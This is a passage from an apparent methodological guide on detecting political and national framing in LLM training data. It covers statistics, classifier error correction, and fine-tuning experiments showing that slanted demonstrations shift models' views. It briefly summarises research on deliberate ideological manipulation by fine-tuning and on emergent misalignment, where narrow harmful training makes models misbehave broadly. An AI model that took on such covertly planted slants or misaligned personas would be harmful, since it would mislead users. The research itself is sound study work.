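*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) uses US Senate speeches about abortion to explain why simple word counts mislead. Ranking words by the difference between the two parties' rates of use put common words such as "to" and "the" near the top. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

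They therefore divide the difference in log-odds by its standard error. For a word that appears y times among n words, in datasets A and B, the calculation is

difference = log[y_A / (n_A − y_A)] − log[y_B / (n_B − y_B)]

standard error ≈ √(1/y_A + 1/y_B)

z = difference / standard error

Suppose two datasets of a million words each contain text about the sea between Japan and Korea, which Japan calls the Sea of Japan and South Korea calls the East Sea. Niigata is a Japanese port on this sea. The counts below are invented.

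| Name | Dataset A | Dataset B | Difference in log-odds | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea of Japan | 80 | 20 | 1.39 | 5.5 |
| East Sea | 10 | 30 | −1.10 | −3.0 |
| Niigata | 3 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.3 |

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the calculation for Niigata adds 0.5 to both counts. Niigata has the largest difference in log-odds, but its z-score is low because the word appears only three times. A z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance if the developer chose the word in advance. But a developer who tests 10,000 words should expect about 500 such scores by chance.

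Monroe and colleagues also recommend adding imaginary counts to both datasets, in proportion to each word's frequency in a larger collection. This pulls each word's estimated difference between the datasets towards zero, so a word needs more evidence to stand out.

Rival names for the same place allow a more direct comparison. In Dataset A, "Sea of Japan" outnumbers "East Sea" 8 to 1, while in B, "East Sea" is more common by 3 to 2. The log-odds of "Sea of Japan" therefore differ by log 8 − log(2/3), or about 2.5, with a z-score of 5.6. This difference in log-odds doesn't depend on how often each dataset mentions the sea.

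The result shows that the datasets differ, but not which one is neutral. Someone also needs to check the counts by eye, because "East Sea" is Vietnam's name for the South China Sea too, and "the Sea of Japan, which South Korea calls the East Sea" adds one to the count for each name even though it attributes only the Korean name to a country.

### Classifying the politics of training data

Classifiers can take a whole document into account. The most extensive study of this kind, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), examined the training data of the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Of these, only OLMo 3 had public datasets for both pretraining and post-training.

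The team drew random documents by reservoir sampling, excluding collections of code and mathematics and any text that wasn't in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the team used the other model's label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the team used Gemma's label.

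| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
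| Dolci Instruct SFT | Demonstrations, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, at 2.46% against 5.4% on average, but its political text leaned further left. The demonstrations' left-to-right ratio of 6.28 is high largely because only 523 documents leaned right. The difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning shares is almost the same in the two datasets, at 1.9 percentage points for the demonstrations and 1.7 for Dolma 3. Developers should report both the ratio, which describes the balance within political text, and the difference, which describes how much of the whole dataset the imbalance affects.

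National data can produce the same contrast. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages, so the controlled outlets' share of all pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Much of the change after mid-2024 occurred because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers.

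### How reliable the political labels are

Ceron and colleagues validated their classifier on an existing set of 2,923 hand-labelled articles from popular American news sites, and on StancePol, 200 documents from OLMo's pretraining data that they labelled themselves. Precision is the share of a classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.

| Test set | Label | Precision | Recall |
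|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Left | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| News articles | Neutral | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| News articles | Right | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| StancePol | Left | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| StancePol | Right | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. If its recall were the same as on the news articles, it would find 590 of 1,000 left-leaning documents and 750 of 1,000 right-leaning ones, so a balanced dataset would look right-leaning. The team therefore thinks it may have underestimated the share of left-leaning text.

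Mistaking neutral text for political text could have the opposite effect. StancePol's left–right test has no neutral documents, so it doesn't show how often this happens in training data. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral demonstrations as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, the true ratio would be closer to 3.6 than 6.28, before accounting for the documents it missed. The published intervals cover only sampling error, not classification error.

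The prompt also defines left and right in American terms. It lists "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, which matches the counts from Congress. But "estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so a dry explanation of American inheritance law contains a term that the prompt lists as left-leaning.

### Why eight issues are limited evidence

Document labels don't show whether a model's opinions resemble those in its training data. Ceron and colleagues therefore measured stances on eight issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. A further model, GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. The dataset's stance on that policy was

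(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

which runs from −1 to +1. They measured the models' own stances with 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, with different wordings and instructions, and the models answered each version 30 times.

The average correlation between a dataset's stances and those of the model trained on it was 0.88. For the OLMo 3 demonstrations it was 0.96.

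However, each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. Falcon 2's correlation was also 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66, with an interval that included zero.

The eight issues are not independent either. Support is the left-leaning position on four of them and the right-leaning position on the other four. If a dataset and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. That alone produces a high correlation between their scores, even if the model's slant came from elsewhere.

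The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably correlate well even with a dataset it wasn't trained on. The team states that its results are associations and do not show that changing the data would change the model by a corresponding amount. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model's stances are as strong as those in its data, since the correlation could be 1 even if the model exaggerated every stance.

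### Correcting a count for classifier errors

A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can correct the total without correcting each label. Sensitivity is the share of framed examples that the classifier flags (the same as recall), and specificity is the share of unframed examples that it leaves alone. If the true proportion is p, the classifier will flag

flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

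Solving for p gives the correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model judges:

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 6% of a dataset, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The estimated share of framed examples is (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.78, or about 5.1%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, about 513 would be framed. The classifier would flag 410 of those and 190 others, so nearly a third of its 600 flags would be wrong even though the total is close to 513.

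When framing is rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.98, the estimate would fall to 2.6%. At 0.94, false alarms would account for every flag, and the estimate would be zero.

A small validation set leaves the corrected estimate uncertain. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 of 100 unframed examples, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, and the corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. With 20 wrong flags among 1,000 unframed examples, the estimate's range narrows to about 3.8% to 6.1%. Both ranges treat the sensitivity as known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

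The validation examples must also resemble the dataset. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. It labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political, so applying the news error rate to Dolma 3 would give a negative amount of political text. The true error rate on Dolma 3 must be lower, presumably because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress.

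The developer can include all this uncertainty by repeating the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing a new random sample from the validation results and the dataset. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in models, does this with the same correction. If many examples come from the same source or seed question, the developer should redraw whole sources. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws whole scientific papers because comparisons about the same paper are related.

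### Scoring countries instead of left and right

Measuring national framing requires a separate scale for each pair of countries, whereas a left–right classifier requires only one. Ten countries form 45 pairs, though only some will have a dispute that appears in the data. An answer about the Senkaku Islands can favour Japan over both China and Taiwan without favouring either of those two over the other.

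For each pair, annotators can label an answer as using the first country's framing, the second country's framing, both with attribution, or neither. Suppose that of 50 answers about the islands, 24 use only Japan's framing, 4 use only China's, 12 attribute both, and 10 use neither. The stance formula gives (24 − 4) / (24 + 4), or 0.71 towards Japan. This score leaves out the 44% of answers that favour neither country, so the developer should publish the four counts as well.

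A scale that covers only one country is harder to interpret. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates negative treatment of the United States from 0 to 3. A text can score 1 for an isolated negative depiction in an objective tone, so an accurate sentence about an American scandal might count. The score would not change if the text also described a Chinese scandal just as plainly.

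Labels should also allow for writers who criticise their own country. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) compared how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe the combatants in 158 wars, measuring how much power and agency the text gives each side and how favourably it treats them. Editions described wars involving their own communities differently from other wars, but the direction of the difference varied. A classifier that assumes every text in Japanese favours Japan would miss this variation.

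Each language needs its own validation set. A classifier may label "grabbed" as hostile in English but miss an equivalent verb in Korean, and that difference in error rates would look like a difference in slant. State media can provide reference examples. Li and colleagues extracted individual facts from Russian and Ukrainian reports and found yes-or-no questions that separated the two countries' coverage of Crimea. Such questions can be easier to translate than a list of loaded words.

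The judges may have national defaults too. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in conflicts, used an American judge, Claude, and rescored every pair of answers with GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. The two judges gave consistent rankings of the tested models. The researchers also hid the countries' names in a subset, which changed the scores only slightly. Two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

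Hiding names works well for checking whether a judge reacts to a country's reputation. It is less suitable for measuring national framing, because replacing "Senkaku" with "the islands" removes the choice of name the judge is supposed to assess.

Agreement between judge models from different countries is limited evidence that they are right, because models trained on much of the same web text can make the same mistake. A developer should have people from the countries concerned read every item the models disagree on and a random sample of those they agree on.

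### Tools that look for unexpected patterns

Phrase lists and classifiers find only what their designers thought to look for. Some newer tools start from the data instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into many separate features. Another model then describes each feature, for example as "uses emojis".

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to compare datasets and to find features that appear together unexpectedly. As a test, they hid ten texts among 990 others. Some of the ten combined conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The autoencoder recovered the planted patterns, while a language model given the texts directly found them only when the texts were in certain orders. Comparing datasets this way also cost between half and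 an eighth as much as using a language model.

A developer could run the same comparison on demonstrations about Japan and demonstrations about China. If "historical grievance" appeared far more often in one group, that would be worth investigating, though the difference might only reflect the questions. The method depends on the features available, and a feature for "disputed territory" might not distinguish one side's name for the territory from the other's.

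Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied preference data by applying an autoencoder to the difference between the two candidate answers. They then checked which features predicted annotators' choices across seven datasets. In one dataset, Community Alignment, an optimistic answer that left out criticism was 12 percentage points more likely to win, after controlling for length. Annotators who reward such answers about their own country could produce national framing without being told to.

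Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can't measure a preference between options it never offers. If both candidate answers always use "Senkaku", the annotators' choices don't show whether they prefer that name, though a developer could wrongly conclude that they do.

### What "neutral" labels and missing facts hide

The classifier for OLMo 3 labelled about 97% of the demonstrations neutral. That category includes both non-political text and political text with no clear lean to the left or right. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, but a smaller group concerned government and elections. "The national day is 1 October" would also count as neutral, since neither American party has a position on it. Most national framing is therefore likely to be in the neutral data, which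 a left–right analysis excludes, so a developer should sample that data separately.

Omission is even harder to measure because there are no words to flag. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of contested history across Wikipedia's language editions, found that editors almost exclusively cite authors from their own country. National bias therefore lies partly in which facts a text includes and which authorities it cites.

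To measure omission, a developer can ask informed readers from each country to list the facts they would expect in an answer, then count how often each fact appears. Suppose 45 of 50 answers about the Senkaku Islands mention that Japan incorporated them in 1895, and only 8 mention that Japan was at war with China at the time. Coverage is 90% for the first fact and 16% for the second. The developer can also count how many of the cited authorities come from each country. Some answers are too short to include every fact, so comparing answers of similar length is fairer.

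Missing questions can also slant a dataset. If 9 questions ask why Argentina claims the Falkland Islands and 3 ask why Britain does, the imbalance may be accidental, since 12 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. With 36 and 12 questions, the chance is below one in a thousand. Counting questions can't detect a dispute that the dataset never mentions, so the list of disputes has to come from outside the data.

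Even a thorough reading of a dataset may not reveal how it will affect a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine learning researchers to predict such effects from the data. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples from which they had filtered any apparent connection to the United Kingdom. The share of answers naming the UK as a favourite still rose from 5.4% to 11.2%, and neither a keyword search nor a model judge had found anything in the data that predicted the increase.

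## Testing whether framed examples change a model

If specialists can barely predict a dataset's side effects by reading it, a developer who finds national framing in the data has to train a model on it to learn whether the framing affects the model. Comparing the model before and after training isn't enough. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning itself can change a model's score on a political questionnaire, so a change in score may not come from the framing. Comparing a base model with its chat version, as *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) does, can't isolate the effect of framing either, because the chat version has been through all of post-training.

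A matched test has four steps:

1. Write one list of questions and two or more sets of answers. The sets should state the same facts, in the same tone and at about the same length, and differ only in framing.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of one model on each set, with identical settings.
3. Ask every copy about topics absent from the training questions.
4. Compare the copies with each other as well as with the original model.

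An experiment on sports teams shows why the second set is necessary. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples each. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, but they changed in similar ways. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both also supported abortion. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, Terry could easily have attributed its increased support for gun rights to the choice of Southern teams.

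### Training on opinions and training on facts

Earlier experiments used political opinions. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six American political topics. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers that leaned the same way on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. They then scored the fine-tuned models' answers as −1 for left, 0 for neutral and +1 for right, and averaged the scores.

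The slant spread to most of the other topics. GPT-3.5, for example, leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some average scores moved by almost 2, the largest change possible. Smaller amounts of data sometimes had an effect too. After 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama 2's score on immigration went from roughly neutral to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers barely changed it. Mixing 1,000 partisan answers with 52,000 generic demonstrations still produced a substantial shift.

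*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) extended this work from two political positions to a range of them. Fine-tuning moved the three models tested towards the intended position, and explicit prompts added only minor refinements.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on facts instead. Reward models score candidate answers so that a developer can train a chatbot to produce the high-scoring ones. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets that covered encyclopaedia entries, science, common misconceptions and very obvious facts. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on one topic.

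The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Political content was an unlikely cause, because it made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers had removed it before training. To test whether writing style could explain the result, they checked whether a simple model of three-word sequences leaned the same way, and it did for only one dataset.

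Fulay and colleagues could not explain the result. They also didn't test a matched set of equally true statements framed differently, so we can't conclude that framing was responsible. Their experiment does show that removing political content from factual data doesn't guarantee a politically neutral model.

### Defensible answers about economics, music and food

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers that fell between partisan opinion and plain fact. The answers passed moderation and, with one deliberate exception, were factually defensible.

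| Subject | Examples | Versions of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Practical finance | 62 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Favourite music | 100 | Conservative country fan, progressive fan of pop and hip-hop |
| Musical appreciation | 150 | Classical snob, open to everything |
| Food safety | 100 | Scientific, accurate in a wellness tone, pseudoscientific (deliberately false) |
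| Personnel policy | 50 | Focused on diversity and systemic causes |
| Food supplements | 50 | Persuasive marketing |

The economics sets answer the same questions in the same dry academic prose but use different facts. In the published sample about taxation, the right-leaning answer emphasises that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning answer emphasises how concentrated wealth is. Both also make judgements that many economists would dispute. The experiment therefore tests the selection of facts and opinion together, not just framing.

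Its first measure is *generalisation breadth*, the range of subjects outside the training data on which the model's answers shift. A model judge gives each answer a score s, from 0 for right-leaning to 1 for left-leaning. For a prompt p and a subject k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = average sₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − average sₖ(p, original model)

The researchers average this over all the prompts on a subject and check whether the average differs significantly from zero. The table below gives the mean of their published shifts for ten subjects, including criminal justice, health, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Negative numbers indicate shifts to the right.

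| Training answers | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Economics, assistant tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Practical finance | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |

All six partisan models shifted in the expected direction on all ten subjects. One subject was non-Western politics, so training on answers that leaned right or left in American terms also affected what the models wrote about other countries. The personnel set had only 50 examples but moved GPT-4.1 about 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics set did.

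Several checks support the result. Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed after the economics training. When the models had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, with no judge involved, the right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time and the left-leaning model chose it 84% of the time. On 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's answers were originally closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics increased it to 0.072. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model except the pseudoscientific one.

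The researchers asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" A judge found extreme content in 28% of the right-leaning economics model's answers, and in none of the answers from the original model or the three balanced economics models.

The main weakness is that Graham and colleagues seem to have trained only one copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset. Their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. This may not matter much, since *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports that copies trained from different random starting points were functionally equivalent, but it would be easy to check.

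### Why the balanced answers moved the model to the right

The balanced economics set is the closest to what a careful developer would write, but training on it still moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten subjects. On average, the shift was about a quarter as large as the shift from the right-leaning set. In the published sample, the balanced answer about taxation weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost, and few reviewers would object to it.

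Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics still has right-coded implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The model may also have moved towards the centre. On economics questions held back from training, the original model scored 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, the exact midpoint. In the opinion surveys, the balanced model's answers became more similar to those of both parties' supporters, but the similarity increased more for Republicans.

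The results for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, make this explanation less convincing. After balanced training, the judge's score for Gemma moved from 0.58 to 0.52, again towards the centre and by more than it did with the right-leaning set. But in the forced choices, Gemma had picked the left-coded option only 39% of the time before training, and balanced training reduced this to 32%, further from an even split. So "balanced" training probably did more than remove an existing lean, at least for Gemma.

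The balanced model also gave more extreme answers than the original to 85 prompts, many of them leading, that were designed to elicit hard-right views. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, its answers averaged 0.28, the same as the right-leaning model's, compared with 0.09 for the original. A developer who tested only neutral questions would have missed this increase.

A set of attributed answers about disputed islands could have a similar effect. If a model usually follows Japan's vocabulary, training it to name all three claimants would move it towards China's position. That might be a useful correction, but the result also depends on the model's starting point, so a reader can't tell from the dataset alone how large the correction will be or whether it will overshoot.

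### How much depends on tone

In the study's cleanest comparison, Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's friendly, organised style but kept the questions, structure and content. Training on the rewritten answers still produced about 63% of the rightward shift and 84% of the leftward shift. The share of extreme answers to the eight open questions fell much more, from 28% to 2%.

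Most demonstrations for chatbots use an assistant tone, so these weaker figures are more realistic. They also mean that a lack of shocking answers is poor evidence that the slant is gone.

One training set in the food-safety experiment gave accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, with much talk of purity and contamination. The model trained on this set scored 0.49 higher for credulity on health questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.35 higher on history and archaeology. Its average score for pushing back on dangerous beliefs, such as reasons for skipping insulin, fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

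This result suggests that wording alone can change a model, but the facts weren't perfectly matched. The scientific sample includes the fact that *Listeria* can grow in a refrigerator, which the wellness sample omits. Credulity also rose by 0.27 on the hobby questions, where scores had barely changed after the economics training. The model may have learned to use a wellness voice everywhere, and the judge may have scored the voice as well as the beliefs. Style is a less plausible explanation for the weaker pushback.

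### Whether prompting can predict the effect

The second measure, *generalisation amplification*, is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the shift from putting a few training examples in a prompt. To measure the prompted shift, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five random question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws.

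For new economics questions, the prompt worked almost as well as training. With the right-leaning set, the prompt gave −0.22 and training gave −0.23. The published figures for the ten other subjects average as follows.

| Economics set | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

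Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will move a model. This works well for the left-leaning set, but not for the right-leaning one. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model 0.11 to the left and the fine-tuned model 0.31 to the right. A developer can use five examples in a prompt to find problems early, but shouldn't approve a dataset just because the preview looks harmless.

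### Gemma 3 and generic data

The effect also appeared in Gemma 3 12B but was much smaller than in GPT-4.1, with average shifts of −0.04 from the right-leaning economics set and +0.09 from the left-leaning set. Training on the classical snob's answers produced no significant shift in the judge's ratings, although the resulting model chose more right-coded options in the forced choices.

Graham and colleagues also retrained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers mixed with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-leaning shift halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and remained significant on only two. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, which the right-leaning examples have to overcome.

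If the same is true of countries, generic data would dilute foreign framing more than it dilutes framing that matches a model's defaults, and American framing in an American model would be the hardest to dilute. This is a guess, and half of the mixed dataset was still slanted answers, a far higher share than in most real datasets. Chen and colleagues found that partisan answers still had an effect at about 2% of the data, but they used an older model and much more openly political text.

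### Does the model infer who is speaking?

One possible explanation for these results is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers everything as that person would. For example, a person's dislike of capital taxes probably helps predict their views on prisons. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a general version of this idea, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

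The models' answers in Graham and colleagues' study fit this fairly well. Neither the right-leaning economics model nor the classical snob was simply "more right-wing". The economics model took up claims about race and intelligence when a prompt presented them academically, but resisted conspiracy theories, as a conservative professor might. The classical snob leaned right on transgender people and left on the environment.

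Further evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow and harmful, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant pattern of internal activity exists before the harmful training. The researchers tested the pattern's role by intervening on it, with random patterns as controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that such training strengthens internal features for roleplay and weakens those for the assistant's identity, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a trained persona appears on the training topics often predicts how often it appears elsewhere. These studies mostly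 involve conspicuous personas, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of training on a dry geography answer.

Terry's sports experiment counts against a simple version of the explanation, because the copy trained as a Southern football fan and the one trained as a coastal fan ended up with similar politics when they should have differed. The result isn't decisive, because both copies had also become less coherent. When Terry asked one to explain an answer about abortion, it replied about anxiety and taco ingredients. Training only on favourites may also have taught both copies to express opinions, whatever the team.

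Some of the effect may come from associations between words. Graham and colleagues found that right-leaning training made models slightly more likely to turn right at a fork and to prefer starboard to port, while choices between east and west did not change. Inferring that the speaker is a conservative economist would not obviously explain a preference for starboard. The models may also have a shared internal representation of left and right. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identified "general political neurons" that, in Graham and colleagues' summary, link a model's positions on different topics. Such neurons could spread a slant without the model inferring anything about a speaker. In their conference slides, Graham and colleagues write that they "don't really know the mechanism yet".

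If a model learns from history answers to respond as a British speaker, it should also start giving British emergency numbers and school dates. Those answers should stay the same if it learns only to favour Britain in historical disputes.

### Experiments with countries

No one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes copies of one model on matched factual answers with different national framings and tests them on new topics. The continued pretraining on Chinese state media used news articles rather than demonstrations, and the experiment that made Qwen3-14B favour the United Kingdom measured a stated preference.

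The closest test across two countries uses survey opinions. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on German and on Mexican answers to the World Values Survey, then tested them on four questions not used in training, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. On a scale where 1 means the model's average answers match the country's, training on Mexican answers raised the match with Mexico by 0.037, but training on German answers lowered the match with Germany by 0.087.

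Training on a country's answers can therefore move a model away from that country on other questions. But da Silva and colleagues compared each trained model only with its original version. Comparing the German-trained models with Mexico's answers as well would show whether the small Mexican gain depended on training with Mexican answers.

Averages like these can make a model appear to lean Western when it hardly distinguishes between personas. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese model answered 7 on a ten-point scale for nearly every persona, whether Chinese, Slovak or American. Its answers were therefore close to the real Slovak and American averages (6.4 and 6.7) and far from the Chinese one (2.8).

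*The Culture Within* (2026) found a side effect of fine-tuning that experiments on national framing should check for. Fine-tuning three models on countries' social norms raised their agreement with those norms by 4.5 to 11.8 percentage points, but the models also learned to follow whatever the prompt stated. When a prompt stated a false norm for a country, they resisted it in only 4% to 15.3% of cases.

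In *CIDAR*, Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues (2024) came closest to a matched pair of demonstration sets. They translated about 9,100 English instructions into Arabic, and reviewers then changed 64.5% of them to correct the language or to replace Western names, places and customs with Arab ones. The team fine-tuned one copy of AceGPT-7B, an Arabic model, on the translated set and another on the localised set. When asked to name a perfume, the localised copy gave a name from the region, while the other tended towards English names. The size of the effect is unknown because the localised set also included about 890 extra questions on Arabic grammar, and the team published only a few such comparisons, with no overall score.

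### A matched experiment with school history

A developer could run the missing experiment with ordinary questions about British and French history, science and geography. Both countries have plenty of text online, and most of the subjects are calm enough for annotators to agree on the facts. Every answer should be in English, so that language doesn't differ between the sets. For "Who invented photography?", the answers might be:

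| Set | Answer |
|---|---|
| British framing | William Henry Fox Talbot was making paper negatives in England by 1835. In France, Nicéphore Niépce had made the earliest surviving camera photograph in the 1820s, and Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839. |
| French framing | Nicéphore Niépce made the earliest surviving camera photograph in France in the 1820s, and Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839. In England, William Henry Fox Talbot was making paper negatives by 1835. |
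| Attributed | Britain and France each have a claim. Nicéphore Niépce made the earliest surviving camera photograph in the 1820s, William Henry Fox Talbot was making paper negatives by 1835, and Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839. |

All three answers contain the same three facts and differ only in their order and emphasis. A fourth set would contain answers to chemistry questions, in the same tone and at the same length, to measure the effect of fine-tuning itself.

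Each set needs about 200 examples, the number used in the economics experiment. Two readers from each country should check the facts without knowing which set an answer belongs to. The developer should also remove the names of people and places and test whether a simple word-pattern classifier can still separate the British from the French answers. If it can, the sets differ in style as well as framing.

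The developer would train five copies on each set, each with a different random seed, and repeat this with a second model from another country, for 40 training runs in all. Graham and colleagues trained 16 versions of Gemma 3 12B in about 1.3 hours on a single high-end chip, so 40 runs on models of that size should take three or four hours.

The test should have 400 questions that British and French people would answer differently. Half would cover history and geography topics absent from training. The other half would be everyday questions that don't name a country, such as "When is Mother's Day?" or "What number do I call for an ambulance?", to show whether the model had inferred that the speaker was British or French. A judge would score each answer from 0 for French to 1 for British, with 0.5 for both or neither, and people from both countries would check a sample of the scores. Another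 100 questions, with the same answer in both countries, would serve as a negative control.

The number 400 comes from a standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d at the 5% significance level:

n = (2.8 × SD / d)²

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the shift varies from question to question. In the Gemma experiment it was about 0.18 for right-leaning economics, so 400 questions would be enough to detect an average shift of about 0.025. A pilot should check whether national scores vary by a similar amount.

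The main result would be the average score of the British-framed copies minus that of the French-framed copies. If both groups moved towards Britain by the same amount, framing would not be the cause, and the developer should suspect the English-language training. If the attributed copies moved relative to the chemistry copies, the supposedly neutral set would itself have a slant, as balanced economics did.

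The developer can extend the test to other countries using the disputed inventions from Guey and colleagues and the paired national accounts of historical events from Salnikov and colleagues, but must first remove anything that the training questions cover. The developer could also ask the questions in French. Repeating the training with 200, 2,000 and 10,000 generic demonstrations mixed in would help show how small a share of the dataset the framed examples must be before their framing has no measurable effect.

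## Comparing the answers of models from different countries

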